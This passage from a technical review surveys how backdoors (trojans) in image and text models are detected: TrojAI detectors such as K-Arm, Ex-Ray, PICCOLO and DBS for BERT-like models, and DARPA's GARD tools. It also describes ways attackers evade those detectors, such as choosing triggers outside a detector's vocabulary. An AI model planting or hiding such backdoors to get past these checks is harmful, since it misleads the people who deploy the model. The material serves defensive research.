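*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that methods in this family assume a trigger that works on every source class. To find the class-conditional triggers of round 2, a detector has to run a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, using only images of the source class. A model with 23 classes requires 506 of these searches, in addition to the 23 for global triggers.

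The test allowed about ten minutes, but *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that *Neural Cleanse* could not finish scanning such a model in 15 hours.

To save time on models with many classes, *Neural Cleanse* ran every search for a few steps and then completed only those with the smallest masks. This shortcut reduced the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 on a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes. Shen and colleagues found that it averaged only 58% accuracy on the TrojAI models of rounds 1 to 4. The mask for the true target class often starts out large and shrinks only after the shortcut has discarded it.

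ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), an earlier detector by several of the same researchers, saves time in a different way. It raises the activity of individual neurons and checks whether the model's answers shift toward one class. It then searches only for patches that activate the most suspicious neurons. But it too can discard the right candidate at the start. In one trojaned model from round 1, ABS missed the neuron that mattered because it examined only the top ten and that neuron ranked 134th.

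K-Arm, the detector that Shen and colleagues built at Purdue and Rutgers, postpones the choice. Its name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each "arm" here is one search, for a class or for a pair of classes. K-Arm first gives every arm two short turns. After that it picks one arm at a time, gives it up to ten passes over the images to find a smaller working trigger, and then picks again. In 30% of cases the pick is random, so an unpromising arm can still return. Otherwise K-Arm takes the arm with the highest score:

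$$A = \frac{s_1 - s}{\tau} + \frac{\beta}{s}$$

Here $s_1$ is the size of the first working trigger the arm found, $s$ is the size of its current one, $\tau$ is the time spent on it, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 100,000. (The published formula has $s - s_1$ instead of $s_1 - s$, which doesn't match its description as a rate of reduction.) Suppose one arm has gone from 600 pixels to 500 in 20 seconds, and another from 4,000 to 1,000 in 10 seconds. The first scores $5 + 200 = 205$ and the second $300 + 100 = 400$, so K-Arm continues with the second, although its trigger is still twice as large. Later, when no trigger is shrinking much, the second term dominates and K-Arm spends the remaining time on the arms with the smallest triggers. It classifies a model as trojaned if the smallest trigger ends up below 300 pixels.

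Even the opening turns take a lot of computation when there are hundreds of arms, so K-Arm screens the arms first. A network trained to label stickered stop signs "speed limit" also learns a weak association between ordinary stop signs and speed limits. K-Arm therefore runs the clean images through the model once and keeps only classes that repeatedly rank in the top quarter of the model's outputs. On models with 1,000 classes, this left about 20 arms for global triggers.

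Reese and colleagues reported that K-Arm cut scan time by 62 to 99% compared with ABS and *Neural Cleanse*. The search still failed on about a tenth of a sample of trojaned models, where the true target class never had the smallest trigger.

### Small triggers in clean models

An exhaustive search also finds small triggers in clean models, so speed alone would not have been enough. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean model from round 2 with two very similar classes, both blue octagonal signs that differ only in a small symbol at the center. A patch that imitates the second sign's symbol makes the model classify the first sign as the second, and both ABS and *Neural Cleanse* reported the model as trojaned. According to the paper, up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in that round had a weakness that was hard to tell from a planted trojan. Researchers call such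 a weakness, which a model learns by itself from ordinary data, a natural trojan.

A stricter limit on size does not solve this. The planted polygons in round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a detector that has to catch the large ones must accept large patches, which are also common in clean models. With the limit at 3,200, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. Round 4 made the problem worse by supplying only two to five clean images per class, down from 10 to 20 in earlier rounds, because a patch that works on so few images is easy to find even in a clean model.

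K-Arm deals with similar classes by searching in both directions. If a small patch turns the first octagon into the second, a patch of about the same size should turn the second into the first. A planted trojan usually works in only one direction, so K-Arm divides the score $A$ for a pair by the score for the reversed pair and favors pairs where the two scores differ widely. This check doubled the scan time but improved accuracy more than any other addition. The figures below are averages over the training models of rounds 2 to 4, excluding those with filter triggers.

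| Detector | Accuracy | Time per model |
|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | 57% | about 32,000 s |
| K-Arm | 79% | 1,773 s |
| K-Arm with screening | 78% | about 140 s |
| K-Arm with screening and two-way search | 89% | 278 s |

Ex-Ray, by much the same group, checks whether a trigger that another detector has found consists of the ordinary differences between the two classes. Reese and colleagues explain the idea with two men, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses, so swapping the noses in their photographs turns each man into the other. Ex-Ray makes the swap inside the network, at a late layer where neurons respond to whole features instead of pixels.

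Let $g$ be the part of the network up to that layer and $h$ the part after it. For an image $x_V$ of the source class $V$ and an image $x_T$ of the target class $T$, Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons $M$ such that

$$h\big(g(x_V)(1-M) + g(x_T)M\big) = T$$

$$h\big(g(x_V)M + g(x_T)(1-M)\big) = V$$

In other words, copying the activity of these neurons from one image to the other reverses both answers. The result, $M_1$, lists the neurons that normally separate the two classes. Ex-Ray then repeats the procedure with images of $V$ and the same images with the trigger added. The second result, $M_2$, lists the neurons through which the trigger works. If the two lists largely agree, the trigger is natural:

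$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) \;>\; \beta\,\min\Big(\sum M_1,\, \sum M_2\Big)$$

This $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1, unrelated to K-Arm's constant. If $M_1$ contains neurons 3, 5, 8 and 12, and $M_2$ contains 3, 5, 8 and 20, they share three out of four, or 0.75, which points to a natural trigger. A planted yellow square would work mainly through neurons that don't help distinguish one octagon from another. Because the search for $M$ is partly random, Ex-Ray also accepts a trigger as natural if each list, used in place of the other, reverses the answers on more than 80% of the images.

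Both equations are necessary because a patch can turn $V$ into $T$ by hiding what is typical of $V$ as well as by adding what is typical of $T$, and an exchange in one direction can miss this. In one clean model, the two lists shared only one neuron when Liu and colleagues used one equation, but overlapped heavily when they used both. They also tried a simpler measure, the distance between the network's activity on triggered images and its activity on real images of the target class. This distance should be smaller for a natural trigger than for a planted one. In their examples, it was 0.74 for the natural trigger and 0.59 for the planted one, so the simpler measure would have misclassified both.

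On the round 2 models with polygon triggers, ABS alone caught 254 of 276 trojaned models but also flagged 218 of the 552 clean ones. With Ex-Ray added, it caught 198 and flagged 19 clean ones. Accuracy rose from 71% to 88%, but 56 trojaned models that ABS had caught now passed as clean. Someone who inspects thousands of mostly clean models would probably accept the extra misses to avoid so many false alarms, while someone about to install one model in a weapon might prefer ABS alone.

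How much Ex-Ray improved accuracy depended on how many false alarms there were to remove. The gain was 17 to 41 percentage points for ABS, 25 for *Neural Cleanse*, and 2 to 15 for SRI's Bottom-up-Top-down detector. The 41-point gain came on the polygon models of round 4, where Ex-Ray reduced the number of clean models flagged by ABS from 355 of 504 to 53.

### Compact and varied candidates

*Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), from SRI and Stony Brook University, introduced TopoTrigger, a method that does not need a separate search for each class. It searches for a trigger that lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer, without specifying what the new answer should be. Because this search can end at the nearest class instead of the attacker's target, TopoTrigger runs it three times per image, with an extra term that rewards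 each candidate for differing from earlier ones in pattern and position.

Unrestrained, such a search tends to return specks scattered over the image, which look nothing like a sticker. TopoTrigger pushes the mask toward a single connected piece of any shape. Picture the mask as a landscape whose height at each pixel is the mask's value, and let floodwater drain from it. Peaks emerge as islands, and as the water falls further, islands join. An island's "birth" is the water level at which it appears, and its "death" is the level at which it joins a higher one. The penalty is

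$$L_{\text{topo}} = \sum_{p \neq p^*} \big(\text{birth}(p) - \text{death}(p)\big)^2$$

where the sum covers all islands except the most prominent, $p^*$. With peaks of 0.9 and 0.6 and a saddle of 0.2 between them, the lower peak adds $(0.6 - 0.2)^2 = 0.16$. Gradient descent reduces this by lowering the smaller peak and raising the saddle, until the second island disappears or merges with the first. The term also made the search quicker, at about 30 steps instead of 50.

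TopoTrigger uses a small neural network instead of an outlier test. The network is trained on models already labeled clean or trojaned, and its inputs are each candidate trigger's size, position, number of pieces and effect on the model's answer. On models held back from the training sets of rounds 1 to 4, TopoTrigger reached ROC-AUCs of 0.90, 0.87, 0.89 and 0.92. The best of five older methods got 0.71, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.58.

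Part of that lead comes from the labeled examples, which methods such as *Neural Cleanse* do not use. With only 25 labeled models from round 4, TopoTrigger's ROC-AUC was 0.77, still well above the older methods. Removing the new topological term, which favors compact triggers, lowered the round 4 score from 0.92 to 0.89. Using a single candidate, which leaves the new diversity term with no effect, lowered it to 0.85. The spread between test runs was 0.02 to 0.06, so the evidence is stronger for varied candidates than for compact ones.

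### Scores in the first four rounds

A detector beat a round if its cross-entropy on the hidden test models was below 0.3465, the program's goal through round 4. The table gives the results that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion, with ROC-AUC first and cross-entropy second.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2020 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| 2, August 2020 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
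| 3, December 2020 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| 4, February 2021 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |

Purdue beat the target in all four rounds, and SRI beat it only in the fourth. In round 3 the two teams ranked the models almost equally well, but SRI missed the target because of the probabilities it assigned. Indiana's score of 6.19 is about nine times the penalty for guessing, a sign of many confident errors.

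Purdue's two detectors in the competition performed similarly. K-Arm had a ROC-AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 in every round, and ABS with Ex-Ray scored between 0.89 and 0.90 in rounds 2 to 4. In round 2, K-Arm just missed the cross-entropy target with 0.35, while ABS with Ex-Ray met it with 0.324. ABS without Ex-Ray did hardly better than guessing in that round, with a cross-entropy of 0.685.

K-Arm's scores on the hidden models were close to those on the public ones, where it had reached 0.89 to 0.91. This is to be expected, since it searches each model afresh and learns only a few settings from labeled examples. Shen and colleagues also tested ULP, a classifier they trained on 500 models from round 1. It took a tenth of a second per model, but its ROC-AUC on the hidden models was 0.59.

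Trigger inversion may not have been the best method in every round. In round 1, the team IceTorch reached an ROC-AUC of 0.97 on the holdout models, but NIST published the score without describing the team's method.

### Triggers that are not patches

A mask and a pattern can't describe a sepia filter, which changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the pixel's original color. For the filter triggers in TrojAI, ABS searched for a filter instead of a patch, representing it as a single small layer of computation applied to the whole image. In round 2 this caught 260 of the 276 models with filter triggers, but it also flagged 293 of the 552 clean models. Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms to 32, but it also reduced the detections to 204. With this approach, the defender has to guess the kind of trigger in advance and run a separate search for each kind.

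Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for something that patches and style changes have in common. A style change alters each image differently but has to produce the same wrong answer, so its effects must converge somewhere inside the network. They observed that the features of triggered images lie on a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of all possible neuron activities, at right angles to the features of ordinary images. Their detector, FeatureRE, therefore searches for a change to the input that also drives the network's inner activity onto such a slice, which requires the trigger to have a consistent effect on the neurons but not consistent pixels. In tests on standard image collections, FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly.

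The next year some of the same researchers generalized the patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, treat every trigger as a replacement of some elements of the input, provided one first writes the input in a suitable form. An image can be a grid of colors, for example, or a sum of waves of different frequencies. If $\phi$ converts the image into that form and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back, the triggered image is

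$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\cdot\phi(x) + m\cdot\Delta\big)$$

When $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula from *Neural Cleanse*. UNICORN searches for $\phi$ along with the mask and the pattern. It also requires the result to act through neurons separate from those that handle ordinary features, because a search that can rewrite the image freely could otherwise just turn it into an image of the target class. Across eight kinds of attack, the triggers it recovered worked on 95.6% of images on average. This is not a detection rate, because it covers only models known to contain a trigger. A wider search also has more ways to find an apparent trigger in a clean model, as ABS did when its size limit was raised.

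## Text models, 2021 to 2022: searching when inputs are words

In March 2021 TrojAI moved from road signs to text, its first change to another kind of model. Reese and colleagues write that adapting a detection method to another kind of model took the teams significant work. The models in rounds 5 to 9 covered three tasks. Sentiment classifiers labeled reviews as positive or negative. Entity-recognition models labeled each word in a sentence as part of a person's name, a place and so on. Question-answering models marked where in a passage the answer begins and ends.

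The evaluators built these classifiers on small published transformers such as BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has about 110 million weights in its standard version, while the largest models in TrojAI's 2024 rounds had 9 billion. The classifiers picked from a short list of answers and did not write text as chatbots do. Most of the detectors below depend on that list, because they try each possible answer as the target class.

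### Why a word can't be nudged

A text model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "judgements" becomes "judgement" and "s". The model uses each token's number to look up a row in a table, and only the values in that row enter the network. BERT's table has 30,522 rows of 768 values each.

Trigger inversion uses gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps, each chosen because it should improve the result. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word can only be swapped for another word. In BERT, for example, "way" is token 2,126 and token 2,127 is a different word, so the token lookup has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

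A search could skip the table and adjust the 768 values directly, but the values it finds may not match any word. Liu, Shen and colleagues give an example in *PICCOLO*, using a round 6 model with the trigger "immensity". The search found values that flipped the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the word with the nearest values, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them.

GBDA, an evasion attack on text models, keeps the table but replaces the token number with a list of weights, one per token. The lookup then returns a weighted average of rows, and the weights can change gradually. This also failed on the same model. "Immensity" consists of the tokens "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA adjusted the three positions independently and arrived at "im", "van" and "duty", which don't form a word, although they flipped 70% of the sentences.

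### PICCOLO: a probability for every word

PICCOLO, the detector that Purdue and Rutgers researchers built for these rounds, puts the weights on whole words. It represents an unknown word by a vector $p$ with one probability for each of 7,000 common English words, and calculates the network's input as

$$e = p \, M_{\text{word}\to\text{token}} \, M_{\text{token}\to\text{values}}$$

The first matrix represents every word as seven tokens, with blanks in front of shorter words, and the second is the model's lookup table. For a known word, $p$ is 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere, so the result is the same as an ordinary lookup, apart from the blanks. For an unknown word, if $p$ gives 0.6 to "immensity" and 0.4 to "way", the last of the seven positions holds 0.6 of "sity" and 0.4 of "way", and the position before it holds 0.6 of "men" and 0.4 of a blank. Raising the probability of "immensity" raises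 all three of its pieces together. With words represented this way, the search found the trigger.

PICCOLO inserts two unknown words into about 20 clean sentences, at the beginning in one run and at the end in another, because some TrojAI triggers worked only in one half of the text. It then adjusts the word probabilities to push the model toward a chosen wrong answer. In sentiment analysis, this search can find ordinary words like "terrible", which would make any competent model classify a good review as bad. When a clean model for the same task is available, PICCOLO therefore penalizes words that also flip the clean model's answers. The buyer in TrojAI's threat model had no trusted copy of the suspect model, but might be able to get another sentiment classifier.

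After the search, PICCOLO takes the 10 most probable words for each unknown word (20 for GPT-2) and tries them singly and in pairs. If any word or pair flips more than 90% of the sentences, PICCOLO reports a trojan.

### When the search finds only part of a phrase

The trigger of another round 6 model was "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it had a high attack success rate. The three words "discern belief commentator" did, but "commentator" ranked 330th in the search results, so finding them would have required trying millions of three-word combinations.

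PICCOLO did rank "belief" highly, and it has a second test for such cases, which checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to a word even if the word alone doesn't change the answer. BERT condenses each sentence into 768 values, which the final classifier takes as input. PICCOLO inserts the word into half of a set of sentences and trains a linear model to tell from these values whether the word is present. Linear models do this easily, averaging more than 90% accuracy across 500 random words. The linear model's weights, $\theta$, show which of the 768 values indicate that the word is present.

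Next, PICCOLO varies each summary value over its normal range and records how far this moves the classifier between the source and target classes. These movements form a second list, $I$. The sensitivity is

$$d = \theta \cdot I$$

In a simplified example, the summary has only three values and $\theta = (2, -1, 0)$. If the classifier relies mostly on the first value, with $I = (5, 0.5, 1)$, then $d = 9.5$. If it relies mostly on the third, with $I = (0.5, 0.5, 5)$, then $d = 0.5$, and the word hardly affects the classifier's output. PICCOLO reports a trojan when $d$ exceeds 170, a threshold its developers chose by experiment. The value of $d$ was 193 for "belief" in the trojaned model and 119 for "ignite", the most suspicious word in a clean model.

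Liu and colleagues measured how much each part of PICCOLO contributes to its accuracy on the 480 test models of round 6. The full method's accuracy was 0.907. It fell to 0.819 when the search worked on tokens instead of words, and to 0.769 without the sensitivity test, mostly because PICCOLO then missed more trojans.

PICCOLO reports an ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, 1,907 clean and 1,932 trojaned, compared with 0.70 for GBDA and 0.53 for T-Miner, an earlier detector that trains a separate text generator for every suspect model. Most of the models came from TrojAI, but several hundred contained types of trojan that the program did not use. In an attack called Hidden Killer, the trigger is a sentence structure, such as an opening clause with "when you", and in Combination Lock it is a pattern of synonyms. PICCOLO searches only for words, but it classified at least 90% of the models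 correctly for both attacks. It seems to detect them because they also change how often certain words appear in the training data. For example, "when you" occurred 3 times in one clean training set and 120 times in the poisoned version.

Triggers that were long natural sentences were harder to detect. In round 5, PICCOLO detected 96% of the models with single-character triggers, 83% of those with word triggers, and 68% of those with phrase or sentence triggers. It missed most of the models whose trigger was a 31-word sentence from an Iain M. Banks novel.

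An attacker who knows about PICCOLO's 7,000-word vocabulary can pick a trigger outside it. On 80 models trojaned with such triggers, PICCOLO's detection rate was 58%. Doubling the vocabulary raised the rate to 83%, but it fell to 52% when triggers came from outside the larger vocabulary. The researchers could not expand the vocabulary past 21,000 words because their graphics card ran out of memory.

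### DBS: lowering the temperature

Much the same group also built DBS, as Reese and colleagues call it, a detector that searches all of a model's tokens. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, describe each position in the unknown trigger as a mixture of all the tokens in the model's dictionary. The share of token $j$ is

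$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\lambda)}$$

This is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers $w$ into positive shares that add up to 1. The search adjusts $w$. The temperature $\lambda$ controls how evenly the shares are spread. Here is a dictionary of three tokens with $w = (2, 1, 0)$:

| Temperature $\lambda$ | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
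| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With the same $w$, the network receives a blend of three tokens at a temperature of 2 and almost only token A at 0.25.

At a high temperature the search is easy, since small changes in $w$ change the blend smoothly. But training didn't include blends, so the network's behavior on them is largely arbitrary, and some blend will flip the answers of almost any model, clean or trojaned. At a low temperature the result is a real token, but the search tends to get stuck on one that doesn't work, because it would have to pass through worse tokens to reach a better one.

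DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it in stages. At regular intervals, it checks whether the current mixture still flips the sentences reliably. If so, DBS halves the temperature. Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a limit of 2, and adds random noise to $w$. DBS can detect when the search has stopped at a local optimum instead of the best solution, which isn't possible in most optimization problems. A real trigger works at every temperature, so a token that works badly can't be the trigger.

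DBS needs both cooling and reheating to work well. In a test with 20 trojaned and 20 clean models per task, DBS without cooling flagged so many clean models that accuracy fell to between 0.60 and 0.63. With cooling but no reheating, it flagged few clean models but missed 20 to 30% of the trojaned ones, while the full method missed 5 to 15%.

Shen and colleagues evaluated DBS on 1,584 transformer models from rounds 6 to 8. The table gives accuracy, not ROC-AUC, on the test sets. The researchers adapted ASCC, UAT and the genetic algorithm, which are methods for evasion attacks, to look for triggers.

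| Detector | Sentiment (round 6) | Entity recognition (round 7) | Question answering (round 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 0.954 | 0.916 | 0.905 |
| UAT | 0.854 | 0.897 | 0.783 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.798 | 0.638 | 0.667 |
| ASCC | 0.766 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| T-Miner | 0.520 | – | – |

DBS's largest margins were 12.2 percentage points over UAT, 23.0 over ASCC, 27.8 over the genetic algorithm and 43.4 over T-Miner, but on entity recognition UAT came within two points of it. The genetic algorithm and T-Miner were so slow that the researchers ran them on only some of the models, while DBS took three to ten minutes per model. DBS also did somewhat better than PICCOLO on the test models of rounds 6 and 7, where PICCOLO's accuracy was about 0.91 and 0.90.

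The same researchers tried to defeat DBS by training trojaned models not to become too confident on triggered inputs. At the strongest setting, detection accuracy fell to between 0.55 and 0.65, while the attack success rate fell to between 43% and 53%. They concluded that such an attack is no longer effective, though an attacker who can try many times might still accept that success rate.

### Scores on the leaderboard

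The PICCOLO paper lists the leaderboard results of Purdue and the best other team for rounds 5 to 7, given as ROC-AUCs on the test and holdout sets.

| Round | Task | Purdue | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, March 2021 | Sentiment | 0.936 / 0.956 | 0.958 / 0.964 |
| 6, April 2021 | Sentiment | 0.943 / 0.918 | 0.919 / 0.907 |
| 7, May 2021 | Entity recognition | 0.920 / 0.917 | 0.908 / 0.895 |

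Purdue led rounds 6 and 7 by at most about two points. Its lead was clearer in cross-entropy. In round 6, Purdue scored 0.255 on the test set, well below the goal of 0.3465, while the next team missed the goal with 0.362.

Liu and colleagues attribute their defeat in round 5 to a flaw in the data. Many of the same triggers appeared in the training, test and holdout models, so a classifier trained on the labeled models could learn to recognize those triggers without searching for them. As far as they knew, the best competing detectors were classifiers of this kind. Purdue also added a trained classifier to its round 5 entry, which raised its score. The search alone had an accuracy of between 0.86 and 0.89 on the test set, depending on the type of network. The triggers in round 6 were strings of random words, and only 48 labeled models were available, which made learning from examples much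 harder.

### Attention that drifts to the trigger

Researchers at Stony Brook University, working with SRI, looked for signs of a trojan that they could detect without reconstructing its trigger. A transformer contains many attention heads. For each token, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over all the tokens in the text. These weights determine how much information the head passes to that token from each one. In many heads, the largest weight for most tokens falls on the same token, such as "brilliant" in a favorable film review.

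In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) found that a trigger draws this focus to itself. When they inserted the trigger "entirely" in front of "brilliant", heads that had focused on "brilliant" switched to "entirely". So did heads that normally focus on punctuation or on the markers at the ends of the text. Among models trained on film reviews, 86% of the trojaned ones had at least one punctuation head whose focus drifted to the trigger, compared with 1% of the clean ones. Switching off all the drifting heads restored 22 to 32 percentage points of accuracy on triggered inputs, so drift accounts for only part of the trojan's effect.

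Their detector, AttenTD, is not given the trigger, so it inserts 5,486 neutral words one at a time and keeps those that flip at least 90% of the sentences. It also tries combinations of the most promising words. It reports a trojan if any of these candidates makes the model's attention drift. Its ROC-AUC was 0.94 to 0.97 on models the researchers had trained themselves, but 0.60 on the sentiment models of TrojAI's January 2022 round.

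The researchers' own models suited AttenTD in two ways. Their word and phrase triggers came from a published list of neutral words, apparently the same list that the detector searches. They also trained the trojan into the whole network, whereas TrojAI's round 5 software, they note, altered only the classifier on top of the transformer. That kind of attack leaves the attention heads unchanged, so the heads cannot have learned to drift.

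### Output scores pooled across tasks

The January 2022 round mixed all three text tasks, which was a problem for detectors designed for only one. *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes TABDet, which uses only a model's final output scores. It takes 62,599 five-word phrases from Google Books and inserts each one at the beginning and end of eight clean texts, producing about a million inputs per model.

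Almost none of these phrases will be the trigger, but a phrase that shares some words with it can partly activate the trojan. In one test, the full trigger cut the accuracy of trojaned sentiment models from 97% to 2%, and two words from a longer trigger cut it to 20%. A few of the 62,599 phrases should therefore produce abnormally low scores for the correct answer.

The number of scores per phrase depends on the task: 32 for sentiment, 96 for question answering and 228 for entity recognition. TABDet makes them comparable by discarding their order and keeping their distribution. It sorts the scores and samples them at fixed ranks, which are closer together at the two extremes than in the middle, and also counts how many scores fall into each range. A second round of sampling gives every model a table of the same size, whatever its task. A small neural network, trained on models labeled clean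 or trojaned, then classifies the table. When the researchers instead summarized the scores by their average, maximum or minimum, the overall ROC-AUC dropped from 0.94 to about 0.6.

They trained TABDet on 210 models from the round and tested it on 210 others, with these ROC-AUCs:

| Detector | Sentiment | Question answering | Entity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttenTD | 0.60 | – | – |
| PICCOLO | 0.87 | – | 0.72 |
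| TABDet, trained on one task | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| TABDet, trained on all three | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Training on all three tasks helped most with sentiment, for which there were only 60 labeled models. The comparison with PICCOLO is uneven because TABDet learned from labeled models made by the same process as the test models, while PICCOLO, which needs no such training, ran with its default settings. The entity-recognition figures come from only 46 test models, 16 of them trojaned.

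Lyu and colleagues limit their claims to triggers inserted as characters, words or sentences, and say that TABDet cannot handle triggers such as a writing style. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), which reprints the work, still lists that limit and the weaker results on entity recognition.

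## DARPA's GARD program and its work on poisoned training data, 2019 to 2026

TrojAI's detectors examined finished models because the program was meant for buyers who never see the training data. A developer who has the data can look for altered examples, remove them and train again, or train the model so that a few altered examples have little effect. DARPA announced its program for such defenses, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in February 2019, the same month IARPA presented TrojAI to applicants. GARD focused more on evasion attacks than on poisoned data.

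### What DARPA asked for

According to DARPA's launch announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), existing defenses protected against attacks chosen in advance but remained vulnerable to others. Adversarial training, which TrojAI used from its third round, has this weakness because it leaves a network vulnerable to attacks that use stickers. DARPA wanted defenses that work against whole classes of attack.

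DARPA's 2019 solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, set three objectives: a theory of why models are vulnerable, general defenses, and a testbed for comparing those defenses. Teams could work on evasion, poisoning, or both. DARPA only "encouraged" them to cover trojans planted through poisoned data, and it scheduled trojan tests for the second phase. Every team that built defenses had to protect image models, plus audio or video models.

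DARPA also barred teams from inventing new attacks, because the program was to rely on published ones, and from working on military systems or datasets. Methods that only detect an attack were out of scope too, which is the clearest difference from TrojAI. A TrojAI detector only has to output a probability, while a GARD defense had to keep the system giving correct answers during an attack, and detection counted only as a step toward that.

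DARPA planned GARD as a four-year program, with a first phase of 12 months and two more of 18 months each, and told applicants to assume a start on December 1, 2019. Hava Siegelmann, the program manager who launched GARD, left DARPA before the research began, and Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over. Draper said in the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast *How to secure AI systems* that the program had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the algorithms, while companies such as IBM and Two Six Technologies and the research organization MITRE did most of the work on testing.

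Intel led one of the teams, with the Georgia Institute of Technology as its partner. The team worked on object detection and looked for coherence across space, time and meaning. For example, a stop sign should not turn into a speed limit sign between two frames of a video, so a sudden change of label is suspicious.

Draper expected DARPA's funding to end in 2024. IBM and Two Six were to keep maintaining the program's software afterward, with help from outside volunteers.

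### Scoring a defense by the accuracy it restores

DARPA based its two main scores on four measurements of accuracy. $N$ is the accuracy of a system that nobody attacks, and $P$ is its accuracy under attack with no defense. $B$ is its accuracy under attack with a standard existing defense, and $M$ is its accuracy under attack with the new one. The scores are

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

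The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of lost accuracy that a new defense restores. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) is the accuracy the new defense restores divided by the accuracy the standard defense restores. If an attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 50% and the new defense raises it to 74%, the new defense has restored 24 of the 40 lost points, a DFOM of 0.6. If the standard defense raises accuracy to 60%, it has restored 10 points, so the DIBD is 24/10, or 2.4.

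DARPA set these minimum goals, with DFOM first and DIBD second:

| Input | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

The last goal for sound and video is odd because meeting it requires a nearly useless standard defense as well as a good new one. A defense can restore at most all of the lost accuracy, so it can be 100 times as good as the standard one only if the standard one restores 1% or less, which is at most 0.4 of the 40 points in the example above.

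For trojans, the two scores are meaningful only on triggered inputs, because on ordinary inputs $N-P$ is close to zero and a defense has nothing to restore.

DARPA published neither program-wide results against these goals nor an overall detection rate comparable to TrojAI's ROC-AUCs. GARD's most visible products are its public tools.

### Tools for developers and testers

DARPA released the tools in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). Draper compared the release to cryptography, where people publish their methods so that others can try to break them. Cryptographers can say how much security a longer key adds, but Draper told the Open Source Initiative in 2023 that nobody could yet make such a statement about defenses for AI.

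The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library of attacks and defenses. It existed before GARD, and IBM developed it further under the program. It covers evasion, poisoning, and attacks that copy a model by querying it or infer facts about its training data. Draper described ART as the tool for people who build AI systems.

Armory, from Two Six, is for people who test systems that others may have built. It runs a defense against attacks from ART under fixed conditions, so that another laboratory can repeat the test. Without fixed conditions, results on poisoning are hard to compare. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) found that the success of poisoning attacks depended heavily on details of the test setup, and that existing attacks might not work in realistic settings. The paper proposed standard benchmarks so that results could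 be compared.

APRICOT (Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText) is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. MITRE researchers designed the patches as evasion attacks to fool object detectors and photographed them from different distances and angles and in different light.

Google Research contributed a set of defenses known to be broken, which students can use to practice finding flaws. This practice is useful because many researchers had published defenses that failed when someone changed the attack slightly.

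### A poisoning test from start to finish

To evaluate a defense against trojans in Armory, a tester picks a source class and a target class, such as stop signs and speed limit signs, along with a trigger and the share of examples to poison. ART then adds the trigger to that share of images and, in the basic version of the attack, changes their labels to "speed limit".

The tester next runs a filter, a program that looks for poisoned examples. All filters in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) share an interface, documented in *art.defences.detector.poison*. A filter takes a classifier, the training examples and their labels, and returns a list of suspected examples. Another function compares this list with the true list of poisoned examples. The tester discards the suspected examples, trains a network on the rest, and runs it on test images with and without the trigger. The main results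 are the accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate.

To tell whether a filter stops a poisoning attack, researchers have to retrain the network on the filtered data and measure the attack success rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images labeled "speed limit" are poisoned, and a filter removes 120 images, 90 of them poisoned. The filter has caught 90% of the poison, but 10 of the remaining 880 images, or 1.1%, are still poisoned. In TrojAI's second round, the evaluators planted trojans with altered images making up as little as 1% of the target class, so the filter in this example might not reduce the attack success rate at all.

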